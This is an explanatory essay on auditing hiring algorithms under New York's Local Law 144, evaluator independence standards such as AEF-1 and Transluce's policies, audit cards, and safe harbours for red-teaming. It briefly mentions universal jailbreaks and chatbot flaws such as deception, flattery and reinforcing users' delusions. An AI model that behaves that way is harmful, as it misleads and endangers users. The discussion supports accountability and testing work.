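The employer chooses the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. Because the two have a contract, these audits fail Birhane and colleagues' strict test for an external audit. In *Code & conduct*, an interview study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) notes that there is no agreed definition of an independent auditor. Auditors told Groves they had trouble getting the data they needed. Most employers rent their hiring tools, so the vendor usually holds the model and its training data.

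The city's rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found test data in 16% of the published reports, including made-up applicants with scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same success rate, so even a badly biased tool would pass such an audit.

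Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same tool but reverses the weights doesn't need one, and applicants have no way to tell which employer is which.

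### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information a job seeker could find. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers from a pilot search, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to half an hour per employer.

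The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report. Employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, so the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

Gerchick and colleagues found more reports in a much longer search, but not many. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 by early November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

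### Why a missing report may not be a breach

An employer with no report on its website may have broken the law. It may also not use such a tool, use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or have posted a report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others broke the law.

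The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 reports would mean a rate below 5% if it covered all of them, but 90% if it covered only 20, including the 18. Some of the 18 may have published voluntarily, since one employer published an audit while insisting that its tool fell outside the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

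The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public archive, which could hold both the audits and the statements.

The reports that employers do publish probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

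Employers have a financial reason to withhold a low ratio. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing the ratio could help someone win more than that in a discrimination case.

Gerchick and colleagues report at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with a much lower rate among individual ratios because each report contains many of them, about 30 in Wright and colleagues' data. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

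Missing data makes many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 200 people applied to the bank without giving their sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 216 out of 1,000, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever they had the numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

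### The Comptroller's review

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how well employers were complying.

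The department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had established that all 17 were violations, but such a large difference suggests that the department's checks were poor.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This would help with null compliance, because a website can't show how much weight a manager gives to a score. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* warned companies to expect tougher enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner and a larger budget.

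The law gave auditors a standard test, and auditors told Groves that it had prompted some companies to adopt wider safeguards for their use of AI. One interviewee described it as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

### AEF-1 and the auditor's own conflicts

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) sets rules for the auditor, whereas Local Law 144 puts the duties on the employer. Among other things, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow policies on conflicts of interest and vulnerability disclosure.

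Transluce wrote both of its policies to meet these requirements. Transluce leads the forum, so its own adoption of AEF-1 is weak evidence that other evaluators will do the same. No law requires evaluators to follow the standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out separate conditions for auditors who work inside AI companies. It asks that these auditors keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and access. No AI company should own or govern them, and their pay must not depend on what they find. The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly auditor.

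Under its independence policy, Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. It may accept payment from a developer for an evaluation if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to do the same.

Donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The donations came with no conditions on their use, so the donors can't choose what Transluce studies, but Transluce is still under pressure because they can stop giving. Publishing the percentages lets readers take that pressure into account when Transluce reports on Anthropic.

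In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does not cover enough conflicts of interest. In an invented example, a man leaves an AI company that he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and that its rules on relatives are too weak.

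Transluce's policy requires staff to report potential conflicts, which would clearly include a job offer from the company under evaluation. But the policy guarantees that Transluce will take a person off an evaluation only if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. If a staff member's sister owned shares in the developer, removal wouldn't be automatic, although Transluce could still decide to act.

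Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's percentages include only donors who worked for a developer when they donated. If an engineer left Anthropic in May, kept a large shareholding and donated in June, the Anthropic figure would not include the gift. Transluce could fix this by also counting former employees and major investors.

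An auditor's hope of future access is the hardest conflict of interest to remove, and disclosing it does little to reduce it. A legal right of access would do more, because the company could no longer punish a critical report by refusing to let the auditor back in.

### When to tell the developer first

Auditors also need a rule for what to do between finding a fault and publishing it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws because early publication affects them differently.

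To count as a security vulnerability, a fault must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Attackers must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. Examples include a flaw that exposes users' data and a universal jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects). Attackers could use either as soon as they read about it, so Transluce generally tells the developer before publishing.

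Transluce generally discloses a vulnerability in a public product within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two sides can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, which include flattery, deception and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot reinforces delusions, for instance, its developer may need months of research to change that. Attackers gain little from knowing about such a flaw, while users benefit a lot because they can switch to a safer chatbot.

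Gender Shades shows the difficulty of setting a fixed deadline for behavioural flaws. A 60-day limit would have expired before any of the three companies released an improved version. Waiting for the slowest company would have left customers uninformed for half a year about error rates the companies already knew.

The line between the two categories is not always clear. Transluce classifies the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, but an abuser could exploit a prompt that reliably produces such conversations. An exception in the policy lets Transluce withhold details likely to do more harm than good. Transluce can also withhold some of its attack prompts to check later whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only the published examples.

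A contract that Transluce signs with a company in return for access may also override the 60-day limit and the rest of the policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows, so readers of an embedded assessment need to see the contract terms as well.

### Audit cards

Local Law 144 and AEF-1 both require some disclosure, but a report can still omit information readers need to interpret it. In 86% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not identify the job the tool was used for.

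*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist to go with every audit of an AI system. Auditors would report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, they would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Consider an invented report: "An independent laboratory asked the homework chatbot HomeHelp 500 science questions. It answered 92% correctly and is suitable for classroom use." An audit card might add the following:

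| Context | What the card adds |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Two science teachers and an engineer who worked for HomeHelp's maker until last year |
| Subject of the test | The July version, for pupils aged 14 to 16; the result lapses when the model changes |
| Method | Multiple-choice questions, with one attempt at each |
| Access and resources | API only, over three days |
| Integrity | HomeHelp's maker chose the laboratory and paid for the test |
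| Review | An outside scientist checked 50 of the answers; readers can send corrections by email |

The 92% may still be accurate, but the conclusion about classrooms now looks weak. It holds only if a chatbot that can pick the right answer can also teach, which the laboratory didn't test. The test also used the API, while pupils would use the app. A school with younger pupils would learn little from the result, and it can't be relied on after the model changes. Even if the laboratory did honest work, the engineer's old job and the payment are reasons for someone else to run another test.

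Staufer and colleagues used the checklist to score 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by the developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity.

Only three of the 20 reports mentioned how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those passages were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources. None stated when its results would be out of date, which is a serious omission for chatbots because their behaviour can change within months.

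The scores measure only how much each report discloses, so an evaluator could do a careless test, describe it fully and get top marks. The three-point scale is also coarse, and Staufer and colleagues accept that filling in a card takes time that small organisations may not have. An auditor could also lie on the card about who paid. But a false statement in a required field is easier to challenge than an omission, and much of the missing information, such as the length of the test, would take a minute to write down.

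### Protection for testers

None of these rules helps an auditor whose account the company closes during a test. OpenAI paused one of CCDH's teenage accounts, and chatbot companies suspended accounts during GAO's investigation. Testers often have to ask for material that a company's terms of use forbid, and testers who pose as other people may break further rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages useful research. It asks AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also protects their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary, because a researcher protected from lawsuits still can't finish a test if the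 company suspends their account.

The companies' main difficulty is that a tester and an attacker can send the same prompts. If anyone could avoid suspension by claiming to do research, attackers would claim it too. A company could ask testers to register in advance, but it could then treat their accounts better, which would defeat the purpose of an undercover test.

One way around this is for an independent body, such as a university, to vet researchers and keep a list of their accounts. The company would suspend accounts as usual, then restore those that the body confirmed belonged to approved testers. The company would learn a tester's identity only after its safeguards had responded. The suspension would still interrupt the test, and small charities and journalists might have trouble getting approval.

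In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for testers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it may affect. Experts at a workshop run by Stanford, MIT and Princeton also called for legal protection and standard practices, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

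Safe harbours for AI research have so far been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published terms that its customers can adopt. Such terms bind only the company that adopts them, so a newsroom testing several chatbots would need a safe harbour from each developer.

Transluce's disclosure policy gives developers a reason to offer researchers safe harbour and not retaliate against them. Transluce may refuse to give advance notice to a developer that offers no reasonable safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers, so that developer could learn about a serious flaw at the same time as everyone else. This threat is strongest for security vulnerabilities, where a few weeks' notice is very valuable, and much weaker for behavioural flaws that the developer couldn't have fixed in time anyway.
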